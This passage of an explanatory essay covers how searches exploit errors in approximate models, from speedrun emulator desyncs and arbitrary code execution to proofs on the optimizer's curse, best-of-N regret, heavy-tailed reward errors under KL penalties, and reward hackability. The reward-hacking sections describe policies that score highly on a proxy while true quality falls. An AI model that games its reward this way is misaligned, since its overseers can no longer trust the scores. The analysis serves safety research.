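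- In *The Legend of Zelda: Oracle of Seasons*, the hero walked over a pit in the emulator and fell into it on the console. The console's memory didn't start with the contents that the run assumed.
- In *The Humans*, the fault was in the script that converted the recording for the replay device. Players fixed it by shifting the presses by one audio sample and rounding the times up instead of down.

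The *Daiku no Gen-san* case shows the risk of using one emulator to check another. Developers often work from the same documents and test programs, so their emulators can share a mistake.

Alyosha started the thread because failed runs tend to expose hardware details that test programs don't cover. At the end of 2024 he reported on TASVideos that failed runs had prompted nearly all of his recent research on the Game Boy Advance. The research had taken a huge amount of time and found relatively few missing details. For the last few failures, he searched for the exact instruction where the emulator and the console began to behave differently, because he had no idea what else to try.

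A recorded run tests an emulator more strictly than ordinary play because it replays the same inputs whatever happens on screen. A person who sees a platform arrive slightly late can jump late too, but a recording may need thousands of frames to match before its last jump works. One developer turned 41 verified runs into an automatic test for a Game Boy emulator, as players discussed in Alyosha's *Console Verification R & D*.

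Even perfect emulation wouldn't guarantee the same result on every Super Nintendo, because the sound chip's clock varies from console to console. The main processor sometimes has to wait for the sound chip to finish a task, and a small difference in the wait can determine whether the game loses a frame. Another player in that thread suggested avoiding moments when the timing is that close, for example by losing a frame on purpose.

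Alyosha measured his own console's audio clock and still couldn't get *Battletoads* or *Mega Man X* to play back. He found that *Aladdin* and *F-Zero* also depend on the clock, and he is now working on a device that adapts to the console as it plays. Differences between consoles matter much less to people who play live, because they appear mostly in loading times and add up to less than a second even over a long run, according to The Gold Split's *Consoles Can Go Faster, Too?*.

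### Playing *Pong* inside *Super Mario World*

At the same event in 2014, a replay device was playing *Super Mario World* on an unmodified Super Nintendo when the game glitched and the screen went black. The console then started a game of *Pong* with Mario's head, followed by *Snake*, though neither game is on the cartridge. The presenters handed the controller to people in the room to show that both games were real. A player called Masterjun had found a way to make the console run new instructions, which the replay device sent as button presses.

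This kind of glitch is called *arbitrary code execution*. It is possible because a console stores both instructions and data as numbers, and the processor runs whatever numbers are at the address it has reached. The Super Nintendo records the state of a controller as two bytes, with one bit for each button, so a device that presses the right combinations can put almost any bytes into memory. Normally the game only uses these bytes to control Mario. The player needs a glitch that sends the processor to an address containing numbers the player has chosen. A few bytes are enough to start with if they form a small program that reads more instructions from the controllers and runs them. The replay team later sent live stereo sound to the console through the controller ports and played it through *Super Mario World*.

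*Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability*, by the security researcher Thomas Dullien, describes what such glitches have in common. A programmer starts with an idea of a machine that has certain states and ways of moving between them. In a Mario game, Mario might be small or big, alive or dead, in one level or another. Dullien calls the imagined machine the *intended finite-state machine* and treats the finished program as an emulator of it that runs on a real processor.

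The real processor and its memory have far more states than the intended machine. The Super Nintendo's 128 kilobytes of main memory can hold 2^1,048,576 different patterns. Some of these correspond to states the programmer intended, and others occur briefly between one intended state and the next. The rest are *weird states*, which have no place in the programmer's design. If a bug puts the console into a weird state, the program keeps running and moves it into further weird states, which depend partly on the buttons the player presses. The button presses now act as instructions for a computer that nobody designed, which Dullien calls a *weird machine*, and exploiting the bug means writing a program for that machine.

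On this view, the designer's intended set of states is itself an approximate model of the program, and it omits the weird states. A more accurate emulator wouldn't have prevented the *Pong* glitch. Masterjun's button presses worked on stage because the emulator and the console behaved the same way in states that the designers of *Super Mario World* had never considered.

A weird state doesn't always give an attacker useful control. Dullien also proved that some programs can be designed so that even an attacker who corrupts memory once gains nothing from it. The proof covers a small program built for the purpose, and most programs have no such guarantee.

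### What the verification counts leave out

In 2024 Alyosha counted 350 console-verified runs among the 3,335 then published on TASVideos, or about 10%. By the end of 2025 there were 516 verified runs. The remaining runs include some that failed and many that nobody has tested, so we can't infer from these figures what share of runs would fail on a console.

The verification counts also depend on who did the testing and which consoles interested them. Seven people carried out all 169 verifications in 2021, according to TASVideos. When the total reached 502, the original Nintendo Entertainment System had 302 of the verified runs and the Super Nintendo had only 10. The Super Nintendo's unsteady audio clock explains part of the gap, but volunteers had also spent years improving the older console's emulators and replay devices.

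Even a successful replay may be weak evidence that the emulator is accurate. *Super Mario 64* runs play back reliably on a real Nintendo 64, although players make them in an emulator with inaccurate timing. Many Nintendo 64 games check the controller again when a frame takes too long to draw, which puts the recorded inputs out of step with the game. *Super Mario 64* doesn't, so the run can stay in step even when the console and emulator take different amounts of time to play it.

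The best-known searches are the ones that succeeded. *Pong* on a Super Nintendo drew a large audience, and a three-day wait for a platform made the news, but players have little reason to write up a search that found nothing. The records therefore can't be used to estimate how often a search of a given length will succeed, though they do show that a patient search can turn a very small error into a large effect, and often exactly how.

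These records probably also undercount runs like the one in *Seaquest*. That run was thought genuine for about three years, until people tried to repeat its glitch in a newer version of BizHawk. When Alyosha asked other players for more examples, one replied that spotting them would take someone who knew both the game and the console well.

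## What can be proved about choosing inputs by a model's score

The records from emulators and speedruns show how particular searches ended, but not when a search must fail or when it is safe. Mathematicians have worked out parts of the answer for simplified searches, and their results depend heavily on what people know about the model's errors.

### A guarantee from the worst-case error

Suppose the model's score m(x) is within e of the true score t(x) for every input x. If a search returns the input a with the highest model score, then the true score of a is at most 2e below that of b, the input with the highest true score.

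1. The model overrates a by at most e, so t(a) ≥ m(a) − e.
2. The search chose a over b, so m(a) ≥ m(b).
3. The model underrates b by at most e, so m(b) ≥ t(b) − e.

Together these give t(a) ≥ t(b) − 2e. The loss reaches 2e only if the model overrates a by e and underrates b by e. With e = 1, for example, it might give a score of 9 to both an input truly worth 10 and one truly worth 8, and the search might return the second.

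The guarantee that the loss is at most 2e holds no matter how many inputs the search tries or how it picks them, even if the person designing the search knows all of the model's errors.

To use the guarantee, people need to know e, but tests on ordinary inputs measure the average error. That average weights the error on each input x by p(x), the input's share of ordinary use, so an average error of A allows an error as large as A/p(x) on x. If the average error is 0.001 and an input makes up a millionth of ordinary use, the model could be wrong by 1,000 on that input.

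In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a neural network on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times the average.

They also proved that bounding the worst-case error by sampling can take an infeasible number of samples. In their setting, the target is itself a neural network of known size, and the learner may choose each sample after seeing the earlier results. For targets with 15 inputs, seven layers and modest weights, guaranteeing an error below 1/1024 everywhere would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe, while achieving a small average error takes far fewer.

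If a target is flat except for one narrow spike, samples that miss the spike look exactly like samples from a completely flat target. If we cut the range of each of 15 inputs into ten parts, the spike could be in any of 10^15 boxes.

Berner and colleagues point out that the impossibility result applies when the learner knows little about the target beyond the size of the network. Some targets are much easier. For example, 1,000 samples fully determine a polynomial in one variable with degree below 1,000. An engineer who knows that the target has this form can therefore get a worst-case guarantee, but nobody has a comparable formula for human approval.

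### The optimizer's curse

Without a worst-case bound, we can still analyze the average case if the errors are random. Suppose the model is unbiased, meaning that its errors for each option average to zero. If we choose the option with the highest score, that score will still be too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Let b again be the option with the highest true value and a the option with the highest model score. The score of a is always at least the score of b, so the same holds for their averages. Because the model is unbiased, the average score of b is t(b), which is at least the true value of a. So, on average, the score of a is at least as high as its true value, and it is strictly higher whenever errors can change which option wins.

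The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when all the options are equally good. Say that each is truly worth 0 and that the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner is then simply the option with the largest error. On average, its score is too high by about

- 0.85 with 3 options
- 1.5 with 10
- 2.5 with 100
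- 3.9 with 10,000.

The average overrating for N options is at most √(2 log N), where log is the natural logarithm, and gets close to this limit for very large N. It grows slowly, so going from 100 options to 10,000 adds only about 1.3. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result to analyse searches with reward models.

In this example the curse doesn't lead to a bad choice, since all the options are equally good. It only leads to disappointment. When the options differ, errors can also make the search pick the wrong one. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction* gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, again with standard normal errors:

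| Distance between neighbouring true values | Average overrating of the winner | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overrating falls as the options move apart because errors decide the outcome less often. The original paper reported only 0.22 for a distance of 1 because of a mistake in the simulation.

### How much of a high score is real

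A search usually faces many options of varying quality. Suppose that their true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V, and that the model adds an independent normal error with variance E. If an option gets the score s, its expected true value is

s × V / (V + E).

With V = E, half of any high score is real and half is error. The expected true value lies closer to the mean than the score does, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. For V = E = 1, a search that keeps the highest-scoring option gives these averages:

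| Options searched | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The winner's score is twice its true value in every row. Both rise as the search gets longer, so the gap between them widens. Somebody who searched 10,000 options would be disappointed with the result but still better off than after searching 100. So the optimizer's curse alone does not produce *overoptimisation*, the stage of a search at which the proxy score still rises while the true score falls.

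Anyone who knows V and E can correct for the disappointment by multiplying every score by V / (V + E). This can change which option ranks first only if some scores are noisier than others. Take V = 1, and compare an option that scores 5 with an error variance of 4 to an option that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5. The first score shrinks to 1 and the second to 2, so the second option is the better choice. In the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistician recalls that Smith and Winkler's remedy is a method of this kind, hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

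The table assumes that an option's error has nothing to do with its true value. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved a weaker guarantee that does without this assumption. They consider K candidate answers scored by a panel of AI judges. The errors of the panel's average score must centre on zero, and large errors must be at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with variance v. Then, on average:

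- the winner's score is too high by at most √(2v log K)
- the winner is truly worse than the best of the K candidates by at most 2√(2v log K).

The second line is the 2e guarantee with e replaced by the largest error among the K candidates. With v = 1 and K = 10,000, the limits are about 4.3 and 8.6. Unlike 2e, these limits grow with K, though squaring K raises them by only about 40%.

### When very large errors are not rare enough

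These results all assume that large errors are very rare. Under a normal distribution, an error of 10 standard deviations practically never happens. Many real quantities, such as financial market returns, take extreme values much more often. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above s falls more slowly than any exponential function as s grows.

Suppose true values are standard normal and an option gets a score of 10. Its true value and error could both be 5, or its true value could be 0 and its error 10. If errors are also standard normal, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because two fairly extreme values are much more likely together than one very extreme value. Now suppose that the likelihood of a large error of size s falls only as 1/s³. A true value of 5 is still very rare, but an error of 10 is now only uncommon, so a true value of 0 with an error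 of 10 is more than 30,000 times as likely as the even split.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens when only options that score above a cutoff are kept and the cutoff is raised without limit. If the errors in the score are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the options that pass falls back, in the limit, to the average of all options, which is no better than picking at random. If the errors have a light enough tail and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the options that pass rises without limit instead.

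The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper is about a common safeguard in training language models. A company starts with a policy that writes reasonable text and trains it to get high scores from a reward model. To keep it from drifting too far, the company subtracts a penalty, so the training maximises

(expected proxy score) − β × KL(new policy, starting policy),

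where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For each output x, take the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x), where P is the new probability and Q the old one. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs of the new policy.

The penalty depends on how much more often the new policy produces certain outputs, not on how high they score. If the scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore raise its average score a lot while incurring little penalty. Suppose that under the starting policy, the chance of a score above s is 1/s². If a new policy raises this chance to 10/s and otherwise behaves as before, the outputs scoring above s alone add at least 10 to its average score.

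- With s = 1,000, the new policy produces such outputs 1% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.08.
- With s = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 outputs, and the divergence is about 0.00015.

By making s larger, we can get the same gain with as small a penalty as we like. The policy's outputs are almost the same as before, so their true quality hardly changes, but rare outputs with extremely high scores raise the average score. This doesn't work when scores are normally distributed, because a score 1,000 standard deviations above the mean is so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000.

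Kwa and colleagues also proved that the penalty can work. If true values and errors are independent and light-tailed, and the true values have no upper limit, gradually weakening the penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit.

The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 chatbot outputs, and the scores mostly looked normally distributed. An automatic search for high-scoring strings didn't find a loophole either. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have had a divergence of about 13 and gained less than 0.03 in score. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, so it could have missed a loophole. A developer can also close the loophole by capping the scores, since scores with an upper limit have no heavy tail. But a cap can do harm when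 extreme values are real. For example, a trading program with capped rewards could get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

If errors depend on true quality, light tails do not guarantee that choosing outputs with higher scores will keep improving quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are standard normal and the model makes errors only on mediocre outputs, those with a true value between −1 and 1. These errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. A very high score could come from an excellent output or from a mediocre one with a large error, and the mediocre one is far more likely because the errors spread more widely than the true values. As the score cutoff rises, the average true value of the outputs that pass approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because better mediocre outputs need smaller errors to pass. With either limit, the average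 does not keep rising, even though the model is unbiased at every level of quality and its errors are light-tailed.

### A small average error can still allow a large loss

People often use reward models for *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out how large this method's *regret* can be if the reward model's error is small on typical answers. Regret is the average true score of a good comparison policy minus the average true score of the answers the method returns. The error, ε, is the square root of the reward model's average squared error over the answers the language model normally writes.

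Drawing N answers and returning the one with the highest score makes any answer at most N times as likely to be returned as in a single draw. Errors on rare answers can therefore count up to N times as much toward the average error. Because ε is based on squared errors, the average error of the returned answers is at most √N × ε. If true scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for 100 answers and 1, the entire scale, for 10,000.

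Huang and colleagues proved that losses of about this size can happen. For every N, up to the point where the loss is as large as the scale allows, some combination of language model, reward model and true scores makes best-of-N lose about √N × ε, apart from logarithmic factors. An ε of 0.01 could mean an error of 0.1 on one answer in 100, or an error of 1 on one answer in 10,000. A search over 100 answers would probably find an error of the first kind, and a search over 10,000 would probably find one of the second.

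A larger N also helps, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The regret from lacking a good candidate shrinks roughly as 1/N, while the regret from errors grows as √N. The best N is therefore roughly proportional to ε^(−2/3). If the reward model had an eighth of the error, the best N would be about four times as large, and the guaranteed limit on regret would fall to about a quarter. In practice people may not know the best N, because it can differ from one question to the next.

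Part of the loss affects any method that relies on the reward model's scores, not just best-of-N. If the language model writes the excellent answer only once in 400 tries, an ε of 0.01 allows the reward model to underrate it by 0.2. The scores then give no reliable way to detect that the answer is better than it looks. Huang and colleagues proved that, with these numbers, every method loses at least 0.05 in some case.

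The same paper describes a method that limits how strongly it favours rare answers, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) judges methods by how often their answer beats a competing answer, rather than by average true score. By that measure, no other method of this type can do much better than best-of-N. Best-of-N looks better this way because a rare, very bad answer counts as only one loss, however much it would lower the average.

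### Two rewards that rank policies differently

The results so far are about choosing a single output, but an agent that learns by trial and error chooses a policy. Its proxy reward is dangerous if a policy that is truly worse can score higher under it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions *hackable* if some policy π scores higher than another policy π′ under one function and lower under the other. This is the same condition as for model exploitation, with the proxy and true rewards in place of a world model and reality.

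Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1 point.

- If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable. The proxy prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, although two clean rooms are worth more.
- If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, it is not hackable. It ignores the kitchen, but whenever it strictly prefers one set of rooms, that set is truly at least as good.

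The second proxy is safe only because the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If the robot may also act at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. For example, suppose one policy cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The proxy gives them 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is useless for choosing between them.

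For a finite list of policies, such as all policies that never act at random, the outcome is different. Apart from some degenerate cases, there is always a useful proxy that differs from the true reward without being hackable. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies first swap places in its ranking. Just before the swap, the changed reward ties the two policies, so it doesn't rank the worse one higher and can serve as the proxy. This guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but not that a proxy somebody has already trained is safe.

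### Why an imperfect world model has a reversal

The proof for rewards doesn't carry over to world models. When a reward function changes, the value of each policy changes in proportion, but a small change in a world model's predictions can have complicated effects many steps later. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore uses a different proof that covers both cases.

A policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each situation, and a designer can adjust them slightly. For any policy, there is a direction of adjustment that raises its value in the model fastest, and another that raises its real value fastest. These are the *gradients* of the two values. Suppose that

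- doing more of action A adds 2 points in the model and 1 in reality
- doing more of action B adds 1 point in the model and 2 in reality.

Each change increases both values. But if the agent does more of A and equally less of B, it gains 1 point in the model and loses 1 in reality. The two values therefore rank the policies before and after this change in opposite orders, which is what exploitation means.

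A change like this exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions. If they point in opposite directions, any step that improves one value makes the other worse. Otherwise, the gradients point the same way wherever both are nonzero, and the paper proves that the model and reality then rank all policies identically. The values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and functions of this kind cannot agree throughout a small region but differ outside it.

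Every world model that ranks policies differently from the real environment is exploitable, unless the model or the environment gives all policies the same value. The theorem applies if the set of policies contains one whose probabilities can all vary a little in every direction. This weak requirement holds for the set of all policies, for the policies within any fixed distance of the best one, and for policies that choose one action almost all the time. Restricting an agent to good policies therefore doesn't remove the problem. The theorem for reward hacking follows as a special case.

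A neural network usually has far fewer adjustable weights than there are situations in which it might act, so the policies it can represent may not have volume in this sense. But the single-step argument still works if the designer adjusts weights instead of probabilities. If the two gradients with respect to the weights point in different directions, a small change to the weights produces a reversal.

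The guarantee that a useful safe proxy exists for finite lists of policies does not carry over to world models. The paper proves this with a task that has two situations and three policies. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and the third does so in only one of the two situations. Every world model ranks the first policy highest and the second lowest, so no safe model with a different ranking exists. The counterexample is less worrying because exploitation is impossible in this task. Whether some simple condition guarantees safety for finite lists in general is an open question.

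### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

A reversal matters little if the two policies are almost equally good. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also defines exploitability with a tolerance ε, which is an amount of reward, not the reward model's error. A model is ε-exploitable if it scores one policy higher than another by more than ε when the other is really better by more than ε.

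The maximum size of such a reversal depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. Its *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.9 gives 10 steps. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the effective horizon is also the largest total discounted reward the agent can expect.

Let δ be the model's worst prediction error, the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next situation after any action. Reversals larger than ε are impossible if the effective horizon is at most

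H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For a 1% error and a tolerance of one reward unit, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1. The term (1 − ε)² is 0 and 4ε/δ is 400, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps.

A small example shows that the limit is exact. An agent receives 1 point for each step it spends in a safe place. One action always keeps it there, and the other has a 1% chance of dropping it into a pit permanently. The model swaps the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 points and always taking the risky one is worth 11/1.1 = 10. Under the model, the risky policy therefore scores exactly 1 point higher than the safe one, although it is really worth 1 point less. At a horizon of 100, the safe policy is worth 100 points and the risky one about 50, so the same 1% error can make the agent choose a policy that loses about half of the possible reward.

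Better models extend the horizon more slowly than one might hope. With the tolerance still at 1, these are the longest safe horizons:

| Worst prediction error | Safe horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 32.6 |
| 0.01% | 101 |

A model that is ten times as accurate allows the agent to plan only about three times as far ahead.

The proof uses the same idea as the 2e guarantee. If no policy's value in the model is more than B away from its real value, then the two gaps in a reversal can't add up to more than 2B. The proof also has the same weakness, because δ is the error for the worst combination of situation and action. A world model that is right 99% of the time could have a δ close to 1, and the safe horizon would then be little more than two steps.

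### Finding errors by asking questions

A model can be accurate on almost every input chosen in advance and still fail when each new input depends on the model's earlier answers. A clear example is the *linear sketch*, a short summary of a long list of numbers that keeps only weighted sums of them. Databases use sketches because they take up little memory and are easy to update.

A sketch that stores only x + y for a pair of numbers gives zero for both (5, −5) and (0, 0), so it can't distinguish them. The designer can make such inputs harder to guess by choosing the weights on x and y at random and keeping them secret. Suppose the sketch stores 7x + 3y. Someone who knows only that (0, 0) gives zero is unlikely to guess any other pair that does. But if they can see the total, they can enter (1, 0) to get 7 and (0, 1) to get 3, and then work out that (3, −7) gives zero.

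Real attackers usually learn less from each answer. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that they can succeed even if the sketch only reports whether an input is small or large. Here the size of an input is the length of the arrow that its numbers describe, and the sketch may give either answer for sizes in between. The attack goes as follows:

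1. The attacker enters many random inputs and keeps the ones that the sketch calls large.
2. These inputs lean very slightly towards the directions that the sketch measures, because an input along those directions looks larger to it.
3. The attacker combines them to cancel out the randomness. This gives one direction that lies almost entirely within what the sketch measures.
4. The attacker repeats the process for the remaining directions, until almost none are left.

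Large inputs that avoid all the known directions now barely affect the sketch, so it must get many of them wrong. The number of questions grows only as a power of the sketch's size, so a computer can carry out the attack in practice. The attack works on every linear sketch that is even slightly shorter than the original list, even if the sketch can use unlimited computing power.

A sketch's inputs can come to depend on its earlier answers even when nobody is trying to make it fail. In one of Hardt and Woodruff's examples, a grocery store uses a sketch to estimate its best-selling items and changes its stock accordingly. The new stock affects later sales, which go back into the sketch. Training against a reward model has the same kind of loop, since each update depends on the scores of earlier outputs. However, a reward model is not a linear sketch, and the theorem gives no number of training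 steps after which it must fail.

Designers can defend an approximate model against a limited number of questions. In *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied CountSketch, a popular sketch for finding the largest entries in a list. An attacker can break the usual version with about as many questions as the sketch has numbers, but a modified version withstands about the square of that number. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes another defence, which is to keep several independent sketches and combine their answers. The number of sketches needed grows as the square root of the number of questions, so about 100 are enough for 10,000 questions.

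Adaptive search also weakens the guarantees for random errors. Afrin and Shihab extend their bounds to searches that learn from earlier scores, but only if the next candidate's error still averages zero, and large errors remain just as rare, given everything the search has seen. A search breaks this condition if it finds a type of answer the judges overrate and keeps producing more of it. The 2e guarantee still holds because it covers every input.

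### Whether training reaches a reversal

Many of these theorems show that a bad case exists, which is much weaker than showing that it will happen. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts every reversal, even one between policies that differ by a millionth of a point or that no training run would produce.

It also counts policies that are truly excellent but get a low proxy score. A robot learning to wash dishes won't discover how to solve climate change, so it does no harm that its reward would undervalue this. Skalse and colleagues are more worried about simple policies of this kind. If training starts near one, the true score may at first rise with the proxy, leading people to trust the proxy, and then fall.

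Actual reversals can be far below the theoretical limit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares actual reversals with the limit in two small examples, which a computer search picked from random models. Both have an effective horizon of 10 steps. The largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35 points, while the limits were 8.79 and 8.52. The first reversal is modest, but the second is almost half of the 10-point maximum that any policy could earn. Both models were also very inaccurate, with worst prediction errors of 81% and 64%, so these examples provide little evidence about reversals in good models.

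The theorem about heavy tails has a similar gap. It proves that some policies get a huge score with almost no penalty, but other kinds of policy also score highly. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, in which case the true value could still rise. The outcome depends on the training algorithm, which the theorem doesn't cover.

If errors are light-tailed and independent, true quality should, mathematically, keep improving, but in experiments with small reward models it eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, because text that a reward model greatly overrates may tend to have features that people dislike. They also say that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the ones they examined.

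## Engineering studies: designs optimised on surrogate models

The theorems do not show how much a real search exploits a model's errors, but engineers can often measure this. They let an optimiser choose a wing or car body design using a fast approximate model, then run a slow, trusted simulation on the chosen design. The difference between the model's prediction and the simulation's result is the model's error on that design.

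### What a surrogate saves

To predict a car's drag, engineers use *computational fluid dynamics* (CFD), which divides the air around the car into millions of small cells and calculates the flow through them. According to *PMRT* (2025), one such simulation takes an average of 20 hours on 1,000 processor cores, and some take several days. A *surrogate model* is a fast stand-in for an expensive simulation or experiment, and today it is often a neural network. *AB-UPT* (2025) reports that a surrogate for car simulations takes a few seconds, while a conventional simulation takes several hours or days.

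A surrogate must be trained on simulations, so it saves computing time only if it is used many times. The dataset behind *CarBench* (2025), a comparison of car surrogates, took more than three million processor hours for just over 8,000 simulations, or roughly 375 hours each. An engineer with only ten designs to compare would do better to simulate them all.

An optimiser may need to try millions. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, optimised the wing of a small glider together with its flight path, which would have taken about ten million calls to a simulator. At one second per call, that is nearly four months. They used NeuralFoil instead, a network that imitates an airfoil simulator called XFoil and is about 1,000 times faster. (An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing.)

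### Fitting a surrogate and searching it

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect designs x₁, x₂, … and their true scores y₁, y₂, …
2. Adjust the surrogate m until the average of (m(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² is as small as possible.
3. Take a design and repeatedly move it a small step in the direction in which m rises fastest.

For the last step, many engineers use an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a group of designs and keeps the ones that m scores best.

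Suppose a design is a single number x between 0 and 10, and its true score is x(10 − x). The best design is x = 5, with a score of 25. An engineer simulates x = 1, 2 and 3 and gets scores of 9, 16 and 21. The straight line that fits these best is 3.33 + 6x, which is off by less than 0.7 at each point. But the line keeps rising, so a search for the highest predicted score ends at x = 10, where the line predicts 63.3 and the true score is 0. The fitting step didn't penalise this error because it had no data near x = 10.

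### Unfamiliar designs and searched designs

A surrogate can also fail on an unfamiliar design that no optimiser helped choose. Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of failure separately in *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design*. They simulated 450 cars, split equally among minivans, SUVs and sedans, and trained a surrogate on most of them. Its average error on cars held back from training was 1.16%.

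They then tried the surrogate on 15 variants of a different sedan, and the average error rose to 14.88%, with an R² of −18.42. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, so the surrogate's squared errors were more than 19 times as large as those from guessing the average. The figure is so extreme partly because the 15 cars were variants of one body and differed little in drag. But the surrogate also ranked them poorly, putting only 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for chance. Retraining it on 120 simulated variants of the new car raised R² to 0.95 and cut the average error to 1.84%. The failure came entirely from unfamiliarity, since nobody had optimised the 15 cars.

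The SUV example shows how a search can add error. The surrogate had trained on variants of this same SUV, whose drag coefficient, a measure of air resistance that doesn't depend on size or speed, was 0.3645. The optimiser found a shape with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.3389, but CFD gave 0.3486. The error was only 2.78%, but it wiped out 38% of the predicted improvement. A small error in total drag can be a large share of the gain that the optimiser is looking for.

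The same surrogate's predictions held up in the other two searches. The optimised sedan had a predicted drag of 0.2966 and a simulated drag of 0.2967, and the minivan's drag in CFD was slightly lower than predicted. One search per vehicle is too few to estimate how often a search ends like the SUV's.

### Errors measured at the optimum

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization*, searched for airfoil shapes that reduce average drag at six speeds just below the speed of sound, where shock waves make drag rise steeply. They repeated each search five times. They trained their surrogate on about 17,000 simulations of 1,420 airfoils. They also gave it a real simulation of each candidate at one cruising speed, so it had to predict only how drag changed at other speeds.

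Engineers measure small drag differences in *counts*, where one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001. On held-out airfoils, the surrogate's predictions of average drag were off by about one count. An evolutionary algorithm then ran for 50 rounds from each of three starting airfoils. The table gives the average reduction in drag, in counts, for the design the surrogate rated best. The last column comes from a search that used CFD throughout.

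| Starting airfoil | Predicted reduction | Reduction in CFD | Search with CFD only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, outside the training data | 22.6 | 12.7 | 33.5 |
| A2 | 19.8 | 16.0 | 23.4 |
| A3 | 92.9 | 65.4 | 91.5 |

All three searches produced real improvements, but these were only 56% to 81% as large as the surrogate predicted. The errors in predicted drag averaged 9.9, 4.5 and 27.5 counts, against about one count on ordinary test airfoils. We would expect some overrating from the optimizer's curse alone, but the errors also grew as the searches went on. Eventually the searches overoptimised, and the predicted drag kept falling while the true drag rose.

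A2 and A3 are better evidence about the effect of search, because A1 was already unfamiliar before the search began. A3's drag was higher to start with, though, which the researchers suspect made it harder to predict, so search may not be the only cause of its error. Simulating every design in the final round and picking the best gained only about 2 to 5 counts over the design the surrogate ranked best.

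The glider experiment isolates the effect of the search more neatly, because Affinita and colleagues changed only whether the optimiser had to keep NeuralFoil's confidence score for its predictions above 0.6. The task was to land in as short a distance as possible. Without the confidence rule, the predicted objective value was 17% lower (lower is better), but confidence fell almost to zero and the airfoil's upper surface crossed its lower one. NeuralFoil still produced predictions for this physically impossible shape. XFoil failed to produce an answer at 92% of the flight conditions tested, and at the rest NeuralFoil's median error was 13%, compared with 3.5% when the rule was applied.

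*Inverse design* starts from a desired result and looks for a design that would produce it. Suppose the desired result is u, the real system gives F(a) for design a, and the surrogate gives S(a). The surrogate's error is d(a) = F(a) − S(a), so

‖F(a) − u‖² = ‖S(a) − u‖² + 2⟨S(a) − u, d(a)⟩ + ‖d(a)‖².

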